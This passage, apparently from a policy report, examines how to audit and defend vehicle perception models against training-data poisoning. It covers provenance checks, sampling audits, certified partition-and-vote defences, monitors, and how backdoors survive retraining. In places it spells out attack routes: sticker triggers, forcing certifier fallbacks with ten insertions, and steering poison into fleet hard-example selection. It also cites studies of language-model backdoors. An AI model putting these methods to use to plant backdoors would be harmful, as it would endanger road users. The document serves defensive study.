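Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving how well the model scores on test data. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data, then produces the proof. The main calculations take 41 to 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. An authority with its own secret test photographs might one day use such a proof to confirm a score without receiving the weights, but it would learn nothing about the training data.

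Trusted hardware, which isolates a calculation and signs the result, is faster than a cryptographic proof. Xia and colleagues point out that the auditor then has to trust the chip maker and the software inside the protected area.

Dataset owners can also insert "canaries", unique items that let them test later whether a model learned from the dataset. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes canaries as stronger evidence of data use than statistical guesses made after training. They could show that a supplier used a dataset missing from its inventory. However, a canary works in much the same way as a backdoor, and a car manufacturer may not want unexplained learned responses in its sign recogniser, even harmless ones.

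### Poison that was there from the start

Provenance shows where data came from and that nobody altered them later, but not that they were harmless at the source. Suppose an attacker puts yellow squares on real "80" signs along a route that the supplier's cars use. The cars photograph the signs, and labellers correctly enter "limit 80". The collection records are accurate, every hash matches and a cryptographic proof confirms that the network trained on exactly these photographs. The network may still have learned to associate the yellow square with "80". Proofs of training data do not rule this out, because they are designed to catch a developer who lies about the data, and here the developer has reported the data accurately.

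Good records still help in such a case. Once somebody discovers the squares, the supplier can find every photograph from that route and every model that used them. Without records, it might have to discard the whole dataset.

Until poisoned data has been discovered, someone has to examine the data's content as well as its history. The NSA recommends software that looks for statistically unusual examples, although Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass screening. The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but in language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, more clean text did little to weaken a backdoor.

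### How many images to inspect

People can also check a random sample. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned, and inspectors look at 10,000. Each poisoned image has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of drawing at least one is about

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This would be reassuring if inspectors always recognised a poisoned image. If they recognise only one in ten, each poisoned image has a 0.1% chance of being both drawn and recognised, and the chance of catching any falls to

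1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The table gives the chance of catching at least one for other combinations. It assumes that the inspectors' successes are independent of one another.

| Images inspected | All recognised | 1 in 10 recognised | 1 in 100 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92% | 22% | 2% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

At ten seconds an image, inspecting 10,000 images takes about 28 hours, and inspecting all of them takes about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. A manufacturer could afford that for a safety-critical model. The table's case for doing so is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the inspector's chance of missing one poisoned image is independent of missing the others. If the attacker used the same subtle alteration on all 250 images, an inspector who misses it once will probably miss it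 every time.

Provenance records make sampling much more efficient. Suppose all 250 poisoned images came from one contractor who supplied 20,000. Inspectors who check 1,000 of that contractor's images have a 71% chance of catching at least one, even if they recognise only one in ten. That is more than three times the chance from the general sample, for a tenth of the work. To get this benefit, the auditor would have to suspect the right contractor or sample each one separately. Checking 1,000 images from each of 50 contractors would take about 140 hours, which is still manageable.

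### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on AI safety in road vehicles that the WP.29 risk catalogue cites, comes closest to a common basis for auditing driving datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe its dataset lifecycle, in which developers derive data requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, design the dataset, and collect and label the images. They then verify that the dataset meets the requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it while the system is in use. The properties they should consider include integrity, traceability and independence (no information may leak between the training and test sets).

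An auditor could ask for most of the records described above under integrity and traceability. But the scope of the standard, as published by the British standards body BSI, covers unsafe behaviour that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and doesn't mention attacks. A developer could therefore carefully record accidental labelling errors without considering that someone might mislabel data deliberately.

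Qualcomm's framework shows how this might happen. Abbaspour and colleagues turn the standard into specific requirements with tests. For example, the training and validation sets must contain at least 10,000 annotated images, a test that a large enough set passes even if 250 of its images are poisoned. The framework also uses established hazard analysis methods, such as going through a process with prompts like "no", "less" and "wrong" to find what could be missing or incorrect. Adding "tampered with" to the prompts would be a small change, but Abbaspour and colleagues leave dataset security to future research.

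CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning set out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. Another clause covers tests of resistance to poisoning. The draft states that no set of measures can remove all the risk, and it allows developers to use alternatives if they justify them.

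The standard is meant to support Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply directly to vehicles. But CEN-CENELEC allows its use for other AI systems, so a carmaker could adopt it voluntarily, or an authority could use its headings as a list of questions. The introduction refers to attempts by "unauthorized third parties", which may not include a labelling contractor with a valid login. An auditor who relied on the standard would have to make sure insiders were also covered.

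In September 2025, WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, presented the UN working party on automated vehicles with a method for assessing datasets. WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) grew out of work with Wayve, a self-driving technology company. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps. Assessors first check whether the data cover the conditions the vehicle may encounter, such as occasional snow in London, and then whether the data reflect how often those conditions occur. The developer can then argue that the system is safe despite any gaps.

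The second step can be measured. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* treats representativeness as a difference between statistical distributions. Such a measure could reveal that a dataset has too few rainy images, but 250 poisoned images in a million can change their share by at most 0.025 percentage points, so the WMG method addresses a different problem from poisoning. An assessor could still address both problems together by asking where the images in each category came from. If one small contractor supplied all the snow scenes, an attacker there could poison the vehicle's behaviour in snow without touching the rest of the data.

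### Who carries out the audit

The supplier's staff know the data best, but some of them may be the people the audit is supposed to check. The vehicle manufacturer is more independent, although it also wants the approval. A technical service could audit the data on the authority's behalf, but GlobalAutoRegs has recorded that these bodies lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. They would probably have to hire people who have run labelling projects and know where labellers take shortcuts.

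The auditor should choose the sample. If the supplier chooses which 10,000 images to show, the 92% in the sampling example no longer applies. The auditor could publish a hash of a secret random number before the supplier registers its dataset, then reveal the number after registration and use it to select the images. This would prevent the supplier from predicting the selection and the auditor from adjusting it to favour or harm the supplier.

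Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle because the method by Choi and colleagues requires the developer to disclose its training data, weights and code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that this may raise concerns about intellectual property and security. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a disconnected computer cluster that both sides trust, with only hashes leaving it. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually reduce the need for access further. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights, after which auditors can request calculations on the hidden data and receive proofs that the answers are correct. For example, an auditor could learn how many photographs came from a particular contractor without seeing any of them.

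Privacy rules can also conflict with traceability. Street photographs contain faces and number plates, which a supplier may blur before deleting the originals. Each blurred photograph has a new hash, and without the original nobody can confirm that blurring was the only change. An independent reviewer could compare a sample of the blurred photographs with the originals before the supplier deletes them, and sign the result.

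Contracts determine how far back the auditor can go. A supplier may have the right to inspect its labelling company but not that company's freelancers, and a manufacturer two steps further down the supply chain may have no inspection rights at all. Suppliers would have to negotiate access before they buy the data, while they can still choose another contractor. If records are missing for images already in the dataset, the supplier can ask for them, have someone else relabel the images, or leave the images out of the next training run.

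## Mathematical guarantees and redundant design

An audit that relies on samples will miss some small attacks. A supplier can therefore train the sign recogniser so that a few poisoned photographs cannot change its output, and a manufacturer can design the car so that a false output does little harm. Some training methods, known as certified defences, come with a proof that poisoning up to a stated amount cannot change a given prediction.

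### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one of the simplest certified defences. The supplier divides the training photographs into, say, 250 parts by a fixed rule and trains a separate model on each part. All 250 models then classify each sign, and the system uses the most common answer.

The rule that assigns a photograph to a part must depend only on that photograph. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. An extra photograph then goes into one part and leaves the other 249 unchanged. The supplier also has to fix the random seed and the order of the photographs, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. One inserted or removed photograph can therefore change at most one vote.

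Suppose 140 models vote "stop", 60 vote "limit 80" and the other 50 are spread over other signs. The attacker does best by turning "stop" votes into "limit 80" votes, because each one narrows the gap by two. After 39 changes the vote is 101 to 99 and "stop" still wins. The 40th makes it 100 to 100, and the result depends on how the system breaks ties. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the attacker cannot change the answer with fewer than

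(n₁ − n₂) / 2

insertions and removals. The proof holds for any trigger and any attacker, because it assumes the worst about every model whose part has changed.

Altering a photograph counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the altered copy to another. The result of the 140–60 vote is therefore guaranteed against up to 39 inserted photographs but only 19 altered ones. If the supplier assigned photographs to parts by a registration number that the attacker could not change, an altered photograph would stay in its part, and the guarantee would hold for up to 39 altered photographs too.

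### The cost in accuracy

With 250 parts, each model in the running example would learn from 640 photographs, or about 13 of each kind of sign if there are 50 kinds. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on a German dataset with 39,209 training pictures of 43 kinds of sign. The last column of the table gives the amount of tampering at which half the test signs were still classified correctly and certified.

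| What the attacker may change | Models | Accuracy | Tampering covered for half the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 50 | 89.2% | 20 insertions or removals |
| Anything | 100 | 55.9% | 4 insertions or removals |
| Labels only | 50 | 97.1% | 25 labels |
| Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 labels |

With 50 models, the general method misclassified about one sign in nine. Doubling the number of models weakened the guarantee and lowered the accuracy, because the individual models were right only 36% of the time and their votes were split among different answers.

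The label-only version does much better because every model can learn from all the pictures, and only the labels are divided among the models. Its 97.1% accuracy shows what is achievable on this dataset, so protection against arbitrary tampering lowered accuracy by at least eight percentage points. But the label-only guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can edit pictures, so it doesn't cover clean-label poisoning.

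The loss of accuracy was greater on a harder task. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small pictures of 1,000 kinds of object. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three models and 18.3% with 16. Even with 16 models, the guarantee can never cover more than eight changes to the training data. Making each network narrower kept the total training time below that of the single model, but running all 16 took about six to eight times as long as running one. That delay could be a problem in a car, which has to read signs in real time.

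The vote also gave some protection beyond what the proof covers. When Wang and Feizi poisoned 32 pictures with a large black patch, the attack success rate was 70% against a single model and 23% against a vote of 16 models. With 128 poisoned pictures, the rates were 95% and 84%, so the extra protection was much smaller.

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) later strengthened the method's guarantees by letting the models' training sets overlap in a controlled way.

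### Certificates for a sign with a sticker

Each certificate applies to one input. A laboratory could certify the readings of 20,000 clean test photographs and still know nothing about a sign with a yellow square on it, because the vote on that sign may be much closer. To benefit from the guarantee on the road, the car would have to run all the models and count their votes whenever it read a sign.

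Suppose it does, and a "30" sign with a yellow square gets 140 votes for "30" and 60 for "80". If the attacker inserted fewer than 40 photographs, the same models trained on untampered data would also have read "30". The certificate guarantees only that the two readings match, not that they are correct. If the yellow square would also have fooled the models trained on untampered data, the car gets the same wrong answer with a valid certificate.

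Newer methods try to cover tampering with both the training data and the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines partition-and-vote training with random noise added to the input. It calculates a joint guarantee using tools from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a published result. The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object.

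Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, let the developer set four limits: how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each picture can change, how far each label can change, and how far the input can change. The way change is measured matters because a yellow sticker changes a few pixels a lot, whereas faint noise changes all of them a little, and a guarantee against one may be useless against the other.

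### Following the poison through training

Other methods keep a single model and calculate how far poisoning could have moved each of its weights. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, replace every number in the training process with a range. Suppose one weight lies between 0.50 and 0.52, depending on what the attacker did, and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight lies between −0.1 and 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, the next value is

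new weight = old weight − 0.1 × slope

which lies between 0.47 and 0.53. The range has tripled in one step, and with this method it never narrows. Part of the growth is artificial, because the calculation combines the worst weight with the worst slope even if no single attack could produce both.

After training, the method runs a test picture through the network using all these ranges, and certifies the answer if every possible result gives the correct class. Lorenz and colleagues certified about 60% of the test pictures for a network that told handwritten 1s from 7s when they trained it from scratch, while guessing would be right about half the time.

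The attacker in that experiment could change every pixel, but only by 0.0001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is about a fortieth of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A yellow square changes pixels by far more than this, so the guarantee does not cover it.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also calculates limits on the weights and applies them to driving and medical images. A later version, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), describes a test on a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. The researchers trained the network on five videos, then retrained only its last layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, where some labels might be poisoned. The guaranteed limit on the steering error worsened as the number of possibly poisoned labels rose. The guarantee covers only the retraining, so it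 would not cover a backdoor from the first five videos.

The most precise results are for the smallest models. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it has provably found the most damaging attack possible. The experiments used a single linear layer with at most about ten inputs and between 80 and 320 training examples. On one dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove the exact answer within an hour only for attacks that flipped up to five labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid but looser limit. The range-based methods could not certify any test accuracy on these small problems.

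A production perception model typically has millions of weights and trains for many thousands of steps, so exact certification is far from usable in a car. Range-based methods are closer, but their ranges would become too wide to be informative long before such a training run ended. Partition-and-vote training avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. It does need enough data in each part to train a decent model.

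The method would also need adapting for outputs other than classes. For a steering angle, the system could take the median of 250 models. If an attacker changes 39 of them, the median still lies between the 86th and 165th smallest of the original values. This guarantee is useful if most of the models give similar angles. It's less clear how to take a vote on boxes around pedestrians, since the models may detect different numbers of pedestrians.

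### Forcing the system to fall back

A certificate is only useful if the car behaves differently when it can't get one. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) points out that an attacker can exploit this fallback. In one of its examples, a self-driving car hands control to the driver whenever it cannot certify its reading of a traffic sign, so an attacker who has planted a suitable backdoor can disable self-driving with a sticker.

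To do this by poisoning, Lorenz and colleagues added pictures with a small white patch and random labels, equal to 1% of the training set. The network could not learn a consistent answer for the patch, so its outputs became uncertain whenever the patch appeared. On the German traffic signs, with a training method designed to help certification, the share of certified readings fell from 83% to 41% when the patch was present. Without the patch, both this share and accuracy fell by only one point, so a supplier would probably not have noticed the attack. Neural Cleanse also found no backdoor, because it looks for a trigger that leads to one particular class.

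The certifiers in this experiment guard against altered inputs rather than poisoned data, but a voting system has a similar weakness. Suppose a car acts only on readings that are certified against at least 30 changes. The 140–60 vote qualifies, but ten well-chosen insertions could reduce it to 130–70, which is certified against only 29, and the car would fall back. The attacker therefore needs only ten insertions to make the car reject the reading, compared with 40 to have a chance of changing it.

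The best reply to this objection is that a needless fallback is usually much less dangerous than reading "30" as "80". The vote also limits an attacker's ability to force fallbacks, since each insertion lowers the certified number by at most one. If the car required only 19, the attacker would need at least 21 insertions to force a fallback. Lorenz and colleagues call for worst-case guarantees of this kind on how often an attacker can make a system abstain. The guarantee still depends on how clear the vote would have been without the insertions, and a sticker that hides part of the numerals may make that vote close.

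They also argue that the fallback must handle the system's full load. If 1,000 driverless cars each call a remote operator once every 50 hours, and each call takes three minutes, the calls keep one operator busy. If stickers along popular routes make every car call once an hour, the company needs 50 operators, and without them many cars will be left standing in the road. A better fallback for an uncertified speed sign would be to keep to the lower of the previous limit and the limit on the map, which requires no operator.

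### Separate channels and shared data

Engineers often add a second channel, such as another sensor with its own software, to cover for faults in the first. If a camera system and a lidar system each independently misjudge one scene in 10,000, both will be wrong in one scene in 100 million. But if 5% of their faults have a cause that affects both, they will fail together in about one scene in 200,000, or 500 times as often.

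Poisoned training data is one such common cause. Adding a second network design achieves little if both networks learn from the same images, since the traffic cones misled all four lane detectors that Han and colleagues tested. A different sensor may not help either, as the combined camera and lidar model showed.

Some shared data is easy to overlook. A supplier may use a camera model to label its lidar scans automatically, and a backdoor in that model can then put false labels into the lidar data. Two suppliers may use the same labelling company or public dataset. They may also adapt the same pretrained network, and a backdoor in it could make both recognisers respond to the same sticker.

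The same applies to partition-and-vote training. If all 250 models start from one pretrained network, a backdoor in it could change all 250 votes at once, and the certificate would no longer hold. Levine and Feizi's label-only version also gives its models shared features, learned from all the pictures, so it has to assume that nobody has altered them.

A manufacturer that claims its channels are independent should be able to list the datasets, labelling companies, labelling models and pretrained weights behind each one. The authority could then look for overlaps. Comparing file hashes would find identical photographs within minutes, but finding resized copies would require a search for similar images.

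It could also ask for a more direct test, in which the supplier adds a known trigger to a copy of its data, retrains every channel that uses the data, and checks whether the comparison between channels still catches the false reading. This is expensive, but it tests the whole design against an actual backdoor.

Even if two channels are independent, the car must still decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each of two recognisers has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the other. The chance that both do is 0.01%, and they would also need to respond to the same trigger to agree on a false speed limit. But the chance that at least one does is about 2%, roughly double the chance for a single recogniser, and an attacker could use that backdoor to make the two disagree.

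Obeying the lower limit is sensible in a town. On a motorway, a car that suddenly slows from 120 to 30 km/h may be hit from behind, so it should instead slow gradually while it looks for another sign. A third independent recogniser would allow a majority vote, but it would need a third set of data.

### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the system's inputs or outputs while the vehicle is driving. For the sign recogniser, it could be a short conventional program that rejects any rise in the speed limit from 30 to 80 unless the map or a second sign confirms it. The program has no training data to poison, and engineers can test every branch of its code. The attacker would have to put stickers on a second sign as well, or tamper with the map.

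The map is a good check only if its speed limits come from a separate source. Some map makers may update speed limits from signs that passing cars have read. If those cars use the same poisoned recogniser, the false "80" could enter the map, and the monitor would then confirm the error.

Other monitors are themselves learned models that raise an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data. In the running example, 800 training photographs contain the yellow square, so a monitor trained on them would probably raise no alarm when the car encountered the square. The supplier should therefore train the monitor on data from another source.

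Missed objects are harder to monitor than false readings because there is no output to check. If a poisoned detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor needs its own evidence that something is there. It could brake for any solid cluster of lidar points in the car's path, whether or not the detector reports an object. But the car would then also brake for spray or a drifting plastic bag, and the European tests require it not to brake hard for a small branch.

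False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. If it wrongly rejects one sign in 1,000 and the car passes 200 signs a day, the car will ignore a genuine limit about once every five days. That is tolerable if the car drives a little slowly as a result, but much less so if it stops each time.

EASA does not let aircraft developers use a monitor to make up for gaps in information security, and this seems right for cars too. A monitor that catches 99% of accidental errors may catch none of the errors that an attacker designed to get past it, so it shouldn't replace checks on who can change the data.

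### Whether a rule could demand a certified number

An approval rule might require that 95% of test signs be read correctly and certified against 20 inserted photographs. Levine and Feizi's general method could certify only half of the German test signs against 20 changes. Even a certificate for 20 changes would be modest, because the smallest attack on lane detectors altered 20 images, and each alteration counts as two changes.

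*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best learning method needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. For 160,000 photographs and an n of 2,000, the limit would be on the order of 80 poisoned photographs, though the conjecture leaves a constant factor open. The paper proves the conjecture only for some simplified tasks.

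The conjecture implies that suppliers can raise the ceiling by finding methods that learn from fewer examples. On the German signs, adding better-chosen altered copies of each picture during training more than tripled the number of changes the vote could tolerate, at similar accuracy.

An authority could choose how many altered photographs a certificate must cover based on which attacks its other checks would miss. If auditors inspected a random sample of the 160,000 photographs, the certificate would have to cover the largest number of altered photographs that had more than a 5% chance of escaping detection. The table shows this number.

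| Photographs inspected | If inspectors recognise every altered photograph | If they recognise 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46 | 477 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 118 |
| 160,000 | 0 | 28 |

Ten altered photographs count as 20 changes, which the vote of 50 models covered for half the German signs. A fairly thorough inspection and a modest certificate could therefore complement each other, provided that inspectors can recognise poisoned photographs. If the poison is well disguised, the number of changes a certificate must cover quickly exceeds any published for traffic signs.

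Counting sources may be more practical than counting photographs. The supplier could put all the photographs from each labelling company or collection team into one part and train one model per part. If 25 such models vote 17 to 5, no five sources can change the result, however many photographs they tamper with. Wang and Feizi mention a related method that divides data by the time of collection. The guarantee would depend on accurate provenance records, and each source would have to supply enough photographs of every kind of sign. An attacker who put stickers on real signs could still affect photographs from several sources at once.

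Requiring a minimum level of certified robustness for all perception models would be a mistake for now. Proofs for detectors and lane models are too immature, and a manufacturer could meet the requirement for signs by installing a recogniser that misreads one sign in nine, which would endanger more people than the attack it prevents. An authority could reasonably accept a certificate as supporting evidence for a simple classifier if the manufacturer states whether it covers inserted or altered examples, for what share of test scenes it holds, and which pretrained weights the proof assumes are unpoisoned. The authority could also require separate training data for any two channels that the safety case treats as independent, since manufacturers can do this with existing technology.

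## Retraining after approval

A test report, a model inspection or a data audit applies to a particular set of weights. If the supplier retrains the sign recogniser, cars on the road can receive new weights overnight, and somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Aviation avoids part of this problem by freezing a model before approval and treating a new version as a design change. For road vehicles, the manufacturer makes this decision first, under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021).

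According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the European Union has applied this regulation since July 2022 to new types whose makers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to new types generally.

### How UN Regulation 156 handles an update

As with cybersecurity, approval takes two steps. The authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system, the processes for preparing, assessing and delivering updates, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has put the documented measures in place before approving the vehicle type. Vehicle approvals stay valid even if the certificate expires.

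Before sending out an update, the manufacturer identifies the cars that will receive it, confirms that the update is compatible with their hardware and existing software, and checks whether other systems depend on the one being changed. It then assesses whether the update affects any type-approved system. The UN text requires the manufacturer to consider whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification", and whether a changed function affects the approval. The manufacturer records its findings, whether it asked an authority for approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.

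If the manufacturer concludes from this assessment that the update affects no approval, it can install the update without asking the authority. Otherwise it applies for an extension or, after a larger change, a new approval. In each case the manufacturer makes the first judgement, so the authority does not rule on updates it is not told about.

Authorities must periodically review the manufacturer's decisions, particularly decisions not to notify them, and may do so by sampling. If a manufacturer issues 60 updates between reviews and the authority examines five at random, each update has about an 8% chance of being examined.

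### The RXSWIN identifier

The regulation also introduces the RXSWIN, an identifier that the manufacturer defines for the software relevant to approval under one UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so R79SWIN covers the software relevant to Regulation 79 on steering. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that each RXSWIN covers and their checksums, as they were before and after every update. Inspectors can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port.

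The manufacturer must change the RXSWIN if new software leads to an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can keep the same identifier, so two cars with the same RXSWIN could have recognisers with different weights. An inspector who reads the identifier learns what the manufacturer decided about an update, but not whether the decision was right. The register would reveal the difference in weights only if somebody asked to see it and the manufacturer had included the weights in the checksums.

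Manufacturers that don't store the identifier on the vehicle must instead declare its software versions to the authority, and update the declaration whenever a version changes. The authority learns more from this alternative, because it would at least receive a new version number after every retraining. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a proposal to remove the duty to update the declaration, on the grounds that other amended rules already require manufacturers to declare the versions.

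The sign recogniser may not have an RXSWIN, because that identifier belongs to a UN regulation and the speed-assistance rules are European Union law. The manufacturer would still have to assess the update, because that duty covers any type-approved system. If the recogniser also supplied speed limits to a driver-assistance system approved under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), retraining could affect the R171SWIN.

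A May 2026 proposal to the UN working party on automated vehicles would add provisions on software identification to 13 regulations, including those on steering, emergency braking and driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would also let manufacturers apply for approvals that distinguish software in registered cars from software in new ones. This would make it easier to tell which version a certificate covers, but manufacturers would still decide when to apply.

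### Where a retrained recogniser enters the process

UN Regulation 156 does not mention trained models, but its definitions are broad enough to include them. It defines software as "digital data and instruction", and a software update can include a change of configuration parameters. Weights are digital data, so a package of new weights should count as an update even if the code is unchanged.

Suppose the supplier has retrained the recogniser with 5,000 new photographs. The car has the same camera and network architecture, performs the same function, and still meets the two-second requirement, so a manufacturer could honestly conclude that no function has changed and no entry in the approval file needs to change. It is less clear whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. On a strict reading they don't, because the technical service tested different weights, but on a looser reading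 they cover any version that does as well in the manufacturer's own tests.

The looser reading is attractive to a manufacturer that wants to release an update quickly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes a proposal to revise UNECE's non-mandatory interpretation document for assessors. The revision covers how manufacturers should assess an update's effect on compliance and demonstrate their processes to auditors. It would be a sensible place to explain how retraining affects old test results.

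An authority could also solve much of the problem by requiring the approval file to include a checksum of the model's weights. Any retraining would then change an entry in the file, and the manufacturer would have to report it. The authority could still decide that no test needed repeating, but it would know that the model had changed.

### Why retraining differs from a software patch

When engineers patch conventional software, they usually change a small part of it. If they correct how a car rounds a speed limit, for example, they can trace through the code to find the functions that use the rounded number and retest them, though they may miss some.

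Retraining adjusts nearly every weight that the supplier has not deliberately frozen. The same weights help recognise many kinds of sign, so training on photographs of new Portuguese signs can change how well the network recognises Finnish ones in snow. Nobody can work out from the new photographs alone which old test results are still valid.

An update can raise a recogniser's overall accuracy and still make the car more dangerous in some conditions. Suppose the old recogniser misread 200 of 20,000 test photographs and the new one misreads 160. The supplier may have corrected 120 of the old errors and introduced 80 new ones. If those 80 are all photographs of "30" signs in heavy rain, the update has made the car more dangerous in heavy rain, even though the recogniser's accuracy has risen from 99.0% to 99.2%.

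The supplier can carry over some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same scenes. If the old model fails on a share p of scenes, and the two models give different outputs on a share d, the new model's failure rate is at most

p + d

because it can fail only where the old model failed or where the outputs differ. After 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% bound on p is 0.03%. If the models differ on 0.5% of scenes, the bound for the new model is 0.53%, about 18 times as high. The old tests are therefore worth much less after even a modest change, unless somebody examines the differences.

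Examining the disagreements need not take long. A difference of 0.5% across 100,000 recorded scenes means 500 disagreements, which a person could review in about an hour and a half at ten seconds each. The comparison needs no labels before this review, so the supplier could run it on far more scenes than it could afford to label.

Retraining also provides an earlier version to compare against when searching for backdoors, which the buyer of a finished model usually lacks. If last month's recogniser reads a stickered "30" sign correctly and this month's reads it as "80", the new training data are worth examining. An assessor could also subtract the old weights from the new ones, as with a public pretrained model. Both methods depend on the earlier version being clean, and comparing outputs also requires a scene containing something like the trigger.

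### Accuracy lost on old cases

A network that learns something new can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels rearranged, then other rearrangements. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier versions fell as the network learned the later ones.

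Their remedy makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. Training minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_new is the loss on the new data, θ*_i is the old value of weight i, F_i measures how important that weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This greatly reduced forgetting. It could have an awkward side effect in a poisoned recogniser, though. If the supplier calculated the importance from data that included the stickered signs, the penalty would help to preserve the backdoor.

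Rearranged digits are an extreme case. A supplier that mixes its old photographs with the new ones should lose much less accuracy, but the loss may still be concentrated in a few conditions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) examined image classifiers that were more accurate overall than their predecessors but misclassified some pictures the predecessors had classified correctly. It calls these errors "negative flips" and proposes training methods that reduce them. An authority could ask for the number of negative flips in each kind of weather and on each kind of sign, which would be more informative than a new overall accuracy figure.

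The UN group on artificial intelligence has begun to consider this problem. In June 2026 Canada proposed adding "regression or catastrophic forgetting" to the descriptions of risks in the group's draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Retraining on clean photographs often erases a backdoor less easily than it erases some useful skills. A backdoor may depend on network units that respond strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to ordinary photographs. When the supplier retrains on ordinary photographs, those units contribute little to the output, so the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights is close to zero and the weights barely change.

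Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining in *BadNets*. They adapted a poisoned network for US road signs to Swedish ones, keeping the early layers and retraining the final layers on clean Swedish photographs. The adapted network classified about 75% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than one adapted from an untampered network. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to about 62%, while the other network's fell by only two or three points. The researchers increased the drop to roughly 25 points by amplifying the units that responded to the trigger, but this also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary signs.

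The trigger in the Swedish network lowered accuracy instead of reliably producing one chosen answer, as one would expect with new final layers. Monthly retraining is a milder change because the recogniser keeps its final layers and its list of possible outputs, so a backdoor is more likely to survive in its original form. The poisoned photographs may also still be in the training set, where they would renew the backdoor every month.

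Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested further training as a deliberate defence in *Fine-Pruning*. For a poisoned traffic-sign model, training on clean data reduced the attack success rate only from 99% to about 92%. When they removed the units least active on clean pictures before training the rest, the rate fell to about 29%. For a face-recognition model, clean training alone removed the backdoor completely. A supplier can't tell in advance which outcome it will get, so several rounds of clean training are weak evidence that a model is safe.

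Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor. One plausible explanation is that the model learns from the contrast when to apply the planted behaviour. In the running example, photographs of similar signs without the yellow square might help the recogniser learn to associate the planted behaviour with the square.

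The study used small language models, and large vision networks may not respond the same way. It is still a reason not to assume that a month of clean photographs weakens the effect of poisoned ones from the month before. A supplier that adds clean data in response to a suspected attack should then retest the model, including with the suspected trigger.

### Poison from the fleet

Fleet data can be easier to poison than its volume suggests, because manufacturers do not keep everything their cars record. Suppose a fleet photographs 20 million signs a month and sends back the 5,000 photographs that were hardest for the recogniser to read. An attacker alters a few real signs, which appear in 50 of the photographs, or 0.00025% of the total. A random selection of 5,000 would probably include none of them. But if the alterations make the signs hard to read, all 50 may be selected and make up 1%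 of the new training data, 4,000 times their share of the original photographs.

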